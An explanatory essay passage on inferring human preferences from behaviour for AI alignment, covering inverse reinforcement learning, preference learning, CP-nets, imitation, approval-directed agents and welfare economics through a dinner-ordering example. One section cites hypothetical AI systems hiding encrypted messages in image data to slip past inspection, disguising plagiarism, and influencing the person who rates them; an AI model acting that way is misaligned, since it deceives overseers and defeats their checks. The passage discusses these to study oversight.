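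With no assumptions about the planner, this isn't very surprising. In other areas of machine learning, researchers escape such results by favouring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct several pairs that are absurd but simple. In terms of the dinner:

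| Preferences | Choice rule | How a program would try to please this diner |
|---|---|---|
| None; everything is worth 0 | Makes the orders we observe, whatever the preferences | Anything will do |
| Whatever the diner orders is worth 1, and everything else 0 | Takes the best option | Copy every order, including the mistakes |
| Whatever the diner orders is worth −1, and everything else 0 | Takes the worst option | Order anything the diner wouldn't |
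| The true preferences, reversed | The true rule, applied to the opposite of the preferences | Order what the diner likes least |

A CP-net can't always represent the preferences in the second and third rows of this table, since a diner may order meals in ways that no single network fits. So considering only CP-nets excludes some absurd explanations. But a CP-net's preference tables can be blank, which represents a diner with no preferences, and any CP-net can be reversed.

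To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the shortest description of the diner's policy is 10,000 bits long. We can obtain the policy from any compatible pair by applying its planner to its reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,900 bits, because otherwise we could describe the policy in fewer than 10,000 bits. We can build the pair with no preferences by adding "do this regardless of what you want" to the policy. If that takes another 100 bits, the pair is 10,100 bits long, at most 200 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. The pairs in the second and third rows are almost as easy to build.

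For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the reward function before using it, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*). Two minus signs hardly lengthen the description, so the true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair we are looking for is longer than the absurd ones, because it contains information that the policy doesn't. Suppose a diner orders white wine with fish, except when the waiter suggests red. That sentence is enough to predict their orders. To give a sensible account of their preferences, we must also decide whether they like white and give in too easily, or like to follow the waiter's advice. We must do the same for all their other habits, and specify how bad each mistake is.

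The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would have to specify the size of the bias for each good. People also disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people changed their minds about which answer to a problem was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

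### What the theorem assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the complexity of the intended pair is only a conjecture. But even if the conjecture is false, the intended pair is only as simple as the absurd ones, so we still can't identify it by its simplicity.

The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable computer language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, but only if one already knew which pair was intended.

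Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting the time a program takes to run makes little difference, since a diner with no preferences takes no longer to simulate than the policy. We could also require the preferences and the choice rule to be about equally complex. This excludes the first three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another elsewhere can still meet the requirement. If the intended pair meets it, so does the reversed pair, because reversing both parts barely changes the complexity of either.

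### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most researchers who infer preferences from actions assume a particular choice rule. In machine learning, this work is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward over time. Each action takes the person to a new state with certain probabilities, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 determines how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

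Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the three most common choice rules. Under the optimal rule, the person always takes an action with the highest long-run value. Under the Boltzmann rule, they follow the logit rule, with long-run values as the utilities. Under the maximum causal entropy rule, they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This bonus can represent people who avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who takes a direct train, although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if they made every connection.

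Even if the Boltzmann or the maximum causal entropy rule is exactly right, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One concerns actions with uncertain results. In the earlier choice between restaurants, fish with white was worth 12 to our diner, meat with white 4, and fish with red 9. If the boat comes in three days out of four, the restaurant that depends on it is worth

0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4 = 10

on average, so the diner prefers it to a certain 9. A meat lover might value fish with white at 8, meat with white at 16 and fish with red at 9. For them, the same restaurant is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10. An observer who sees only where the two people go can't tell them apart, although their preferences about the dish are opposite when the wine is white.

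The other ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. Suppose people can book a table today for dinner tomorrow, and *γ* is 0.9. A gourmet gets nothing from booking, 10 from the dinner and 0 from cancelling. An organiser gets 9 from booking, nothing from the dinner and −10 from cancelling. Today, booking and then dining is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the gourmet and 9 to the organiser. Tomorrow, both would lose 10 by cancelling instead of dining. They therefore behave identically, even though only the gourmet values the dinner itself.

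In general, this ambiguity takes the form

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γΦ*(*s′*) − *Φ*(*s*),

where action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and *Φ* is any function that gives each state a number. In the example, *Φ* is 10 for having a booking and 0 otherwise.

Skalse and Abate prove that under these two choice rules, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only in these ways. This ambiguity is harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same, because all the reward functions that produce a given policy rank every policy in the same order. Behaviour under the optimal rule is less informative, since it shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

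These people choose differently when conditions change. If the boat comes in only one day in four, the restaurant that depends on it is worth 6 to our diner and 14 to the meat lover, so our diner goes elsewhere and the meat lover still goes there. If *γ* falls to 0.5, the dinner plan is worth only 5 to the gourmet but still 9 to the organiser. If an evening at home is worth 7, the gourmet will stay in and the organiser will book.

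Even a tiny change in the environment can matter. Suppose fish with white is worth 262 to someone and meat with white −746. With a 75% chance of fish, the restaurant is again worth 10 on average, but with a 74% chance it is worth about −0.1. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that two reward functions can be indistinguishable in one environment and differ by 1, the maximum, in another, however similar the environments are. This is a worst case, and few people have preferences as strong as those in the example.

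### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

No simple rule describes people exactly, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors in the assumed rule are harmless:

| Assumed rule | Errors that still allow us to find the best policies | Errors that still allow us to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only the wrong degree of randomness |
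| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only the wrong weight on unpredictability |

The second row is fairly encouraging. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule only needs people to be more likely to take a best action than a worse one, and doesn't need to know how often they make mistakes or how mistakes depend on what is at stake. Even this condition fails for the guest who prefers the more expensive wine but names the cheaper one 60% of the time.

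None of the three rules is robust to errors about the discount factor or the probabilities of outcomes. For example, if the person with extreme feelings about fish puts the chance of fish at 75% and the observer assumes they put it at 74%, the observer may greatly misjudge what they value. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error of this sort can put the inferred reward function at least half the length of their scale away from the true one.

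Errors about discounting are likely in practice. Most methods assume that each further step of delay reduces value by the same proportion, but a good deal of evidence suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and less so later.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. Under the logit rule, someone who values white wine at 0.004 more than red chooses white 50.1% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.9% will conclude that the person prefers red. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous choice rule has this weakness. However, their proof relies on people who hardly care either way, and they suggest that excluding such people might help.

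### How the comparisons came about

People's reported comparisons involve neither discounting nor uncertain results, but learning from them requires other assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine the comparisons that developers use to train language models, in which people say which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. The aim is to predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared yet. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow three conditions from the study of cause and effect:

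- Consistency: the recorded answer is the one that the person would give to that comparison.
- Unconfoundedness: which comparison a person faces is unrelated to how they would answer it.
- Positivity: every comparison has some chance of coming up.

If all three hold, the proportion who preferred a response among the people who saw the comparison is the same as we would expect if everyone saw it.

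When unconfoundedness fails, a learner can add a false arrow to a CP-net. Suppose 50 diners prefer white wine with every dish and 50 prefer red. After each diner chooses a dish, the restaurant asks which wine they prefer. Of those who prefer white, 40 choose fish and 10 choose meat. Of those who prefer red, 10 choose fish and 40 choose meat. So 80% of the people eating fish prefer white, compared with 20% of those eating meat. A learner that pools these answers will infer that the preferred wine depends on the dish, although this isn't true of any diner. Assigning the dishes at random would bring both figures close to 50%.

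Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a similar problem with a public collection of comparisons between responses. One group of labellers had judged how helpful the responses were and another how harmless, and the groups had written different kinds of prompts. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's prompts. When trained only on each group's judgments of its own prompts, all three models tested predicted its judgments of the other group's prompts correctly less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions improved as the researchers mixed the two groups' prompts. A model that learned to describe the responses separately from the labellers' goals also did better than the simplest model. But the researchers gave the models each labeller's goal, which a developer often won't know.

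Positivity can also fail in degree, when two features nearly always occur together. In another experiment, a response's score depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. They then tested the models on new responses with the same correlation, and on responses where the correlation was negative:

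| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The first column of results hardly changes, so testing a model on more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. Similarly, if our diner's restaurant nearly always served white wine on the terrace and red indoors, it would be hard to learn whether people care about the wine or the place.

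The three conditions allow us to predict people's answers, but a group of contrary labellers could satisfy them too. To get from answers to rewards, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar still assume the logit rule, and even then they can infer only the difference in reward between two responses.

### Watching the person in more situations

One remedy is to observe people in more situations. Changing the boat's schedule distinguishes our diner from the meat lover, and offering an evening at home after a change in *γ* distinguishes the gourmet from the organiser. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity under the maximum causal entropy rule. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly want researchers to deliberately vary the features of responses rather than rely on whatever data people happen to produce.

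An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows the value and limits of this approach. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the winning pair. These preferences are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases.

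We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she then folds winning hands, she presumably wants him to win. But to conclude this, we must assume that she now acts on what she knows and isn't making a mistake. The contrary diner takes the worst option in every situation, so we can't discover this however many situations we observe. Observing more situations helps only if we assume that the person follows the same known choice rule in all of them.

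We may also be able to look at how Alice reaches her decision. If she were a computer program, one line might estimate her chance of winning and another might make her call when that chance is above a half. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would still have to know that the number represents her chance of winning, regardless of its label. This is much harder to establish for a human brain.

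### Learning the choice rule from data

We could try to learn people's biases instead of assuming a choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't learn both the biases and the preferences from behaviour alone. But we can learn the choice rule separately, using tasks where we already know what the person wants.

Suppose we pay our diner a euro whenever they pick the white token in a game, and nothing when they pick the red one. If they pick white in 80 rounds out of 100, we can estimate that they make mistakes 20% of the time and use that rate to interpret their dinner orders. We could also use the game to detect a diner who is contrary about everything, because they would keep turning down money we know they want.

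Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues showing that inaccurate choice rules can lead to large mistakes about rewards, and that the mistakes shrink as the rules improve. This is more hopeful than the worst-case theorems. However, Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they learned the choice rule and the rewards in separate steps.

We must still assume that we know what the person wants in the game and that they follow the same rule at dinner. A diner who plays carefully for a euro may still let the waiter choose the wine, and the game would not show whether they mind which wine they get.

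### Asking the person

We could ask the diner whether they mind. If they sincerely answer, "I'd rather have had white, but I didn't like to say so", that settles the question as no record of orders could. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend asking people the reasons for their preferences, because this can reveal the goals that shape their answers.

Speaking is formally an action, so the theorem applies to it too. A person could have the reverse of the preferences they state, and follow a rule of stating the opposite of what they prefer. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much easier to accept than a complete theory of how they choose what to order for dinner. If everybody used "prefer" for the option they liked less, we would conclude that the word had a different meaning rather than that everybody was misreporting their preferences.

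People may be wrong about their own preferences. Someone who has always ordered white wine with fish may say they prefer it, although they have never tried anything else. So a person's own account helps only if we assume that they are sincere and know what they want.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but some are very modest. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people choose what they prefer more often than not, and this is enough to rule out the diner who always chooses the dish they like least.

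That assumption won't reveal the preferences of someone who always orders the conventional wine. For that we need a more specific one, such as "people who order a wine to impress their companions would rather drink something else". More specific assumptions can reveal more preferences, but they will also be wrong about more people.

People often agree when they make such judgments about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, and hope that researchers can find a small set that is sufficient. Agreement is evidence of what those shared assumptions are, but it doesn't show that they are true of a particular person. A diner who always lets the waiter choose may be too shy to object, or may enjoy being looked after. Two observers who disagree about the reason will infer different CP-nets from the same orders, and seeing more orders won't resolve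 their disagreement.

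## Approaches that do not infer goals from behaviour

Two observers who disagree about why a diner lets the waiter choose can't settle the question by watching the diner. But a program that only has to order the diner's dinner may not need to know why. It could follow priorities somebody has written down, copy the diner's past orders, or propose a dinner and see whether the diner approves. It could also rank dinners by what the diner chooses, without any claim about what the diner has in mind. Each approach avoids a troublesome step in inferring preferences, but relies on something else instead.

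### A second CP-net for priorities

Suppose the restaurant's fish comes from a stock close to collapse. The diner's orders contain no information about that, or about how much it should count. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2019) describe a system they developed with Andrea Loreggia and Brent Venable. Someone writes priorities, such as protecting the stock, as a second CP-net over the same variables. A program compares the two networks and follows the diner's preferences only if they are close enough to the priorities.

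In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) propose using CP-nets to represent ethical principles as well as preferences. They argue that ethical principles order decisions just as preferences do, often without numbers, and that what people consider right can depend on the context. A program trained on examples of dilemmas might also learn to judge, but it might not be able to explain its judgments. They take the idea of measuring distance from Amartya Sen, who suggested in 1974 that a moral code could be a ranking of people's preference rankings. Measuring how far each CP-net is from a reference "moral CP-net" would give such a ranking.

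A CP-net can't represent every preference ordering, so it may only approximate the right one. Comparing two options can also take a long time, which is a problem in an emergency when both options are terrible.

### How far apart two networks are

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) measures how far apart two networks are by adding up their disagreements over all pairs of outcomes. A pair adds 0 if both networks order it the same way or neither orders it, 1 if they order it in opposite ways, and a penalty *p* if only one orders it. The distance is this total divided by the number of pairs that at least one network orders. It is 0 for identical preferences and 1 for exact opposites, such as those of our usual diner and the contrary one.

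The penalty has to be at least 0.5. Otherwise the distance would violate the triangle inequality. Two networks that order a pair in opposite ways are 1 apart on that pair, but their distances to a third network that leaves it unordered would add up to less than 1. They used *p* = 0.5 in their experiments.

To protect the fish, we can take the diner's own network and reverse the dish row, so that meat ranks above fish. Eight pairs of dinners differ in the dish but are in the same place, and the two networks order all of them in opposite ways. Another eight pairs differ in both dish and place, and only one network orders each of those. The networks agree about the other twelve pairs, two of which neither of them orders. The distance is therefore

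(8 + 8 × 0.5) / 26 = 0.46.

So changing one row out of four moves us almost halfway to the opposite preferences. Changing other rows has less effect. Suppose the fish is fine, but the white wine comes from a vineyard that mistreats its workers. The priorities now rank red above white with either dish, which reverses only the row for wine with fish. The two networks then order two pairs in opposite ways, and only one of the networks orders another five. The distance is (2 + 5 × 0.5) / 23 = 0.20.

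Going through all the pairs is hopeless with twenty variables, and Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues conjecture that no fast exact method exists. They offer two approximations that use only the tables. The first applies when the variables can be listed with parents before children in both networks at once. It extends each network to a full ranking by treating earlier variables as more important, and counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With *m* two-valued variables, a row that differs between the networks adds

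2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *k*)

such pairs, where *f* is the number of variables later in the list and *k* is the number of parents. If we list the dish first, then the wine, then the place, reversing the dish row adds 2⁴ = 16 of the 28 pairs, so the approximate distance is 0.57. If we list the place first, it adds only 2³ = 8, and the approximate distance is 0.29. The exact figure of 0.46 lies in between, and nothing in the diner's preferences favours either list.

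The second approximation needs no shared list. It weights each differing row by the number of swaps the row covers, doubled for every child of the variable. In tests on random networks, the task was to decide which of two networks was closer to a third. The first approximation was wrong about 9% of the time and the second about 13%. For nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute, while either approximation took 27 milliseconds.

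A neural network can be faster and more accurate still. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, trained one on pairs of random CP-nets whose distance they had computed exactly. It receives the graph and tables of both CP-nets and estimates the distance, or just picks which tenth of the scale the distance falls in. These are the results for one version of it:

| Variables | F-score for picking the right tenth | Average error, neural network | Average error, second approximation |
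|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

The F-score is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.19. The paper reports F-scores above 0.70 at every size, but none of the three versions scored that high with seven variables. When the neural network picks the wrong tenth, it is usually off by only one. With seven variables, the network takes about 0.14 milliseconds per comparison, compared with 4.65 for the second approximation.

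These averages may understate the neural network's errors for our purpose. A program that has to decide whether a diner is "close enough" depends most on accuracy at small distances, but two random CP-nets are usually a moderate distance apart, so the training data included few very similar pairs. In a small trial with the distances spread more evenly, the network's errors were about twice as large.

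### What the thresholds let through

The decision procedure has two thresholds. If the distance between the diner's network and the priorities is below the first threshold, the diner gets their own favourite. Otherwise, the program works down the diner's ordering until it finds a dinner within the second threshold of the one that ranks first under the priorities.

Suppose the first threshold is 0.25. The priorities about fish are 0.46 away, so the program looks for a compromise. Those priorities rank meat-red-terrace first. If we measure the distance between two dinners by counting the variables on which they differ, and allow a distance of at most one, the program rejects fish-white-terrace, which differs from meat-red-terrace in two variables. The next dinners in the diner's ordering are fish-white-indoors, which differs in three, and fish-red-terrace, which differs in one, so the program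 orders fish-red-terrace.

This is a bad compromise. The diner still eats the fish, but now with the wrong wine. The program has moved from the diner's favourite, fish-white-terrace, to an outcome that both networks rank lower. This happens because counting variables ignores which ones the priorities concern.

It would be better to use the ordering in the second network, for example by accepting a dinner only if the priorities rank at most one other dinner above it. That leaves meat-red-terrace, meat-white-terrace and meat-red-indoors, and the diner likes the first of these best. But if we allow two dinners above it, fish-white-terrace also passes and the diner eats the fish after all. The ethical result therefore depends heavily on the thresholds, and whoever sets them should test them on actual decisions.

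The first threshold, 0.25, also has a problem. The priorities about the vineyard are only 0.20 away from the diner's preferences, so the program never looks for a compromise and serves the white wine. If the priorities had reversed the row for wine with meat instead, the distance would also have been 0.20, although the same dinner would then be best in both networks. The distance measures how much two people disagree over all possible dinners, so it is a poor guide to how bad the next dinner will be.

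In an earlier set of slides, Rossi suggested merging the two networks and giving the moral one priority, so that preferences count only where they are consistent with it. That would rule out the white wine, but it would also let any moral ranking, however trivial, override any preference. If an option is simply forbidden, it is even easier to remove it from the choices. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable point out that such hard constraints suit ethical theories that divide actions into permissible and impermissible.

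Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable report in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) that complying with the principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the user's own preferences. This result does not show whether the fish survives.

When the priorities are written down, nobody has to infer what is right from anyone's behaviour. We still need the diner's own network, with all its assumptions. We must also assume that whoever wrote the second network chose well, and Rossi and Mattei ask who should choose, given that ethical views differ between cultures and change over time. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) offers a partial answer: keeping the two networks separate lets different people supply them and lets us change how they are combined. A town council could revise the list of endangered fish without interviewing any diners.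 This makes disagreements about the priorities visible and correctable, but people still have to resolve them.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system because they change, depend on context and can be objectionable. It proposes that each system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

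A program that takes dinner orders has roughly the role of a waiter. Its standards might be to ask about allergies, mention that the fish is from yesterday, and not push the most expensive bottle. None of these comes from the diner's past orders. They also protect a diner who is too shy to complain, and whose behaviour would therefore give an observer no reason to adopt them.

But a good waiter also finds out what the diner wants. The norms for the role don't determine whether to serve red or white wine, so a program that follows them still has to ask, compare or observe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still use preferences, and they list CP-nets among the models that can handle incomplete ones. They treat a preference as one consideration among several, so it no longer has to represent everything we care about.

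This approach assumes that the people affected can agree. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives an example from health care. Nurses may focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment, although both professions accept principles such as autonomy and justice. Pooling everyone's preferences would blur these differences, which is a reason for separate norms. But Li warns that negotiation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values. Groups without the time or institutions to take part could end up with systems that serve them worse.

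Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that no single agreement has to cover everybody, because they envisage many systems, each with its own norms. Far fewer people have to agree on norms for a restaurant's program than for a general-purpose assistant. That makes agreement more likely, but it doesn't help the restaurant's dishwashers get a say in the norms.

### Copying what the person does

The simplest way to order for someone is to order what they would have ordered. An imitating program records each order and the situation it was made in. When the same situation comes up again, the program repeats the order, or picks among the past orders in the proportions the person chose them.

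Copying a diner's choices requires no choice rule, since nobody has to infer a preference from the dinner order. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour is compatible with any preferences is not a problem here, because all the explanations it allows predict the same order. If the diner is the contrary one who always takes the worst dinner, the copy will choose as badly as the diner, but no worse.

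A program that copies the diner's choices won't choose any better than the diner does. If the diner picks the wine they like less one time in five, so will a program that matches their proportions. Having the program always pick the most common order would remove random slips, but only if slips are rarer than correct choices, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. A guest who prefers the more expensive wine but politely takes the cheaper one 60% of the time would then get the cheaper one every time.

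A program can also copy patterns that the diner did not cause. In the earlier record of ten fish dinners, the diner took white on seven evenings, but red was sold out on five of them. A program that ignores the menu will order white 70% of the time, although the diner took it only 40% of the time when they had a choice.

So the menu has to be part of the situation, which makes the number of situations large: eight dinners can form 247 different menus of two or more. Even a regular customer won't have ordered from most of them, so the program has to treat some menus as alike, and which ones are alike depends on what the diner cares about. The arrows in a CP-net can be used to decide this, but an imitator needs some other way to decide which menus are alike.

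*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a method in which a program keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far, acts only when they all imply the same choice, and otherwise asks. Suppose the diner has had white wine with fish on the terrace and red with meat indoors. They may be matching the wine to the dish or to the place. For fish indoors, the first hypothesis predicts white and the second predicts red, so the program asks. This method avoids serious errors if one of the hypotheses is right, but efficient versions exist only for fairly simple sets of hypotheses.

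Imitation also makes it hard for a program to use information the person lacked. The diner who gambled on the fishing boat went to the second restaurant because they thought the boat had probably come in. A program that copies the decision will go there even if it has just received a report that the boat is still at sea. To use that report, it would have to separate what the diner wanted from what the diner believed, which imitation was meant to avoid.

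Taylor and colleagues therefore consider a more ambitious target, "do what a trusted human would have done" after some time to think. A system that hit this target should do no worse than the trusted person would with the system's abilities. The target would leave out hasty mistakes and could include information the program has about the boat. But the behaviour to be copied mostly never happens, and somebody has to decide whom to trust and how much thinking is enough.

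Imitation is also hard to score. One proposal is to train a second program to tell the imitations from the person's real answers, and to reward the first program when the second mistakes an imitation for a real answer. If the second program detects only bad grammar, the first will learn only to be grammatical. Taylor and colleagues add that a careless definition might reward a system for operating on the trusted person's brain to find out what they would have done.

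### Acting on the person's approval

A program can propose a dinner and let the diner rate it, instead of predicting what the diner would order. It learns to predict the ratings and proposes the dinner with the highest predicted rating. TAMER, a method Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, trains software this way and uses only the rating of the next action. Paul Christiano uses the term "approval-directed agents" for systems that do what a person would approve of, given time to consider.

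The diner judges the proposal, so the program doesn't need to know why they like it or how they would have chosen on their own. People often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had, which gives approval an advantage over imitation. The diner may never have tried sole with a light red wine, and the program couldn't learn the pairing from their past orders, but they can still say it sounds nice.

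Ratings have the same weaknesses as other answers. A polite diner may rate everything highly. Slovic's work on prices and choices suggests that a diner might also rate one dinner higher and then pick the other. So a program that acts on ratings must assume that the ratings rank the proposals correctly, which is a fairly mild choice rule for ratings.

It must also assume that the diner can judge the proposal. On the earlier figures, the first restaurant is worth 9 to the diner, and the second is worth 12 if the boat came in and 4 if it stayed at sea. A diner who thinks there is an 80% chance that the boat came in expects the second to be worth 10.4 on average, and so rates it above the first. If the program has information that the boat stayed at sea, it will still get the higher rating for proposing the second restaurant, which is then worth only 4.

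Taylor and colleagues argue that a cleverer overseer isn't enough to catch such things, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. A program that writes novels could plagiarise one and disguise the wording, and a much more intelligent reader might not notice. Their strongest example is a program that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the last digits of the colour values. Those digits normally look random, so inspecting the pictures won't reveal the messages without the key.

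In reply, Christiano suggests having the system produce a report with each action, and rewarding the report for helping the overseer judge the action, even when the action then scores worse. Given the report "the boat did not come in", the diner rates the second restaurant 4 and the first 9, which solves the problem. For a novel, the report could list the works it borrows from. This is persuasive where we know what could go wrong. Taylor and colleagues concede that nobody knows what a report should contain in general, since it would have to cover faults we haven't thought of.

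A capable system might also learn to influence the person who rates it. If it chooses each action only for the next rating, as TAMER does, it has no incentive to change the diner's tastes over time. But it could still learn that calling a dish "our celebrated fish" gets better ratings than calling it "fish".

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of ratings. They usually fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the system to get high scores. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the system to be more likely to give the responses people preferred. This method still assumes something about how people compare responses, although it may not appear to.

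It isn't. The method fits the system to the comparisons by supposing that people prefer response *a* to response *b* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[ln(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)) − ln(*π*(*b*)/*π*₀(*b*))])),

where *π*₀ is the system's probability of giving a response before training, *π* is the probability afterwards, and *β* is a number that the developers set. This is the logit rule again, with *β* ln(*π*/*π*₀) as the utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly list the method among those that assume a reward or utility function.

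The assumption affects what the system does. Suppose a program initially proposes white and red equally often, and people prefer white in 73% of comparisons. Under the logit rule, this corresponds to a utility difference of 1. With *β* = 0.5, the logarithms in the formula must then differ by 2, so the trained program proposes white e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as red, or 88% of the time. The program should always propose white if everybody wanted white and the other 27% of answers were slips, but if 27% of the diners really want red, it should find out which diners they are. The formula gives 88% in both cases because the logit rule converts the 73% into the same utility difference whatever caused the disagreement.

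### Judging welfare from choices alone

Economists have a different reason to avoid assumptions about people's minds. They often need to judge whether a policy makes people better off, and ordinary revealed preference does not work when people choose inconsistently. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, instead ranks *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when both are available.

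Suppose a restaurant offers up to three dinners, all on the terrace: fish-white, meat-red and meat-white. The diner takes fish-white or meat-red, whichever comes first on the list, and never takes meat-white if there is anything else. If we count the order of the list, there are twelve lists of two or three dinners, and eight of them contain any given pair:

| Pair | Times the first is chosen | Times the second is chosen | Ranking |
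|---|---|---|---|
| fish-white, meat-white | 5 | 0 | fish-white above meat-white |
| meat-red, meat-white | 5 | 0 | meat-red above meat-white |
| fish-white, meat-red | 4 | 4 | neither above the other |

(When the diner chooses neither dinner in a pair, they have chosen the third.) No single ranking fits these choices, since the diner chooses fish-white over meat-red on some lists and meat-red over fish-white on others. Bernheim and Rangel's relation includes only the two conclusions that every list supports, which are that fish-white and meat-red are each better than meat-white. A restaurant could therefore stop serving meat-white without harming this diner, but the relation does not rank the other two dinners against each other.

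The relation can't contain a cycle if the person chooses something from every menu. Suppose *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, and the person had to choose from all three. Whichever they took, something ranked above it would be available, so by definition they could not have taken it. The same argument works for longer cycles.

Bernheim and Rangel make no claim about what the diner really prefers, so they need no rule that turns preferences into choices. They do need some judgments about welfare, such as that the order of the list doesn't affect how good the dinner is. They call features like this ancillary conditions, and someone has to decide which features qualify. If the diner enjoyed taking the first thing on the list, the order would belong in the description of the outcome.

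The larger assumption is that what a person consistently chooses is better for them. An option they choose from a menu can never rank below anything else on that menu, because they chose it when the alternatives were available. The relation alone therefore never implies that someone made a mistake. If a diner always orders the conventional wine but would enjoy the other one more, they are by definition better off with the conventional one.

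Bernheim and Rangel allow one exception. We may discard choices if there is evidence, other than the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood their options. For example, we may discard a diner's refusal of the house white if there is such evidence that they wrongly believed it was sweet. This seems right for measuring welfare, but someone must again decide which choices count as mistakes, and different people will discard different ones.

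In practice the relation may also contain very few rankings. If the diner is distracted one evening and orders meat-white when the other two dinners are available, both rankings in the table are lost. A diner who slips once in a hundred dinners has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in a hundred evenings. For dinners that have already appeared together, more data can only remove rankings, whereas it usually makes an estimate more precise.

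Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, in *Welfare Economics and Bounded Rationality* (2014), argue that we should model how a person decides and use the model to judge what is good for them. Suppose another diner prefers fish-white to meat-red and meat-red to meat-white, but reads only the first two lines of any menu. When a menu starts with meat-red and meat-white, they take meat-red without seeing fish-white. Bernheim and Rangel's relation then can't rank fish-white above meat-red. Anyone who knew about the reading habit would ignore the menus that list fish-white third and find that the diner takes fish-white whenever they see it.

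*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) treats inconsistent choices as the result of an underlying preference that some mental process has distorted, and infers the preference using a model of that process. One example is satisficing, where a person takes the first option that is good enough. Satisficing can make Bernheim and Rangel's relation misleading as well as incomplete. If every menu we observe lists meat-red before fish-white, and a diner finds both good enough, they will never order fish-white when meat-red is available. The relation then ranks meat-red above fish-white, even if the diner would enjoy fish-white more.

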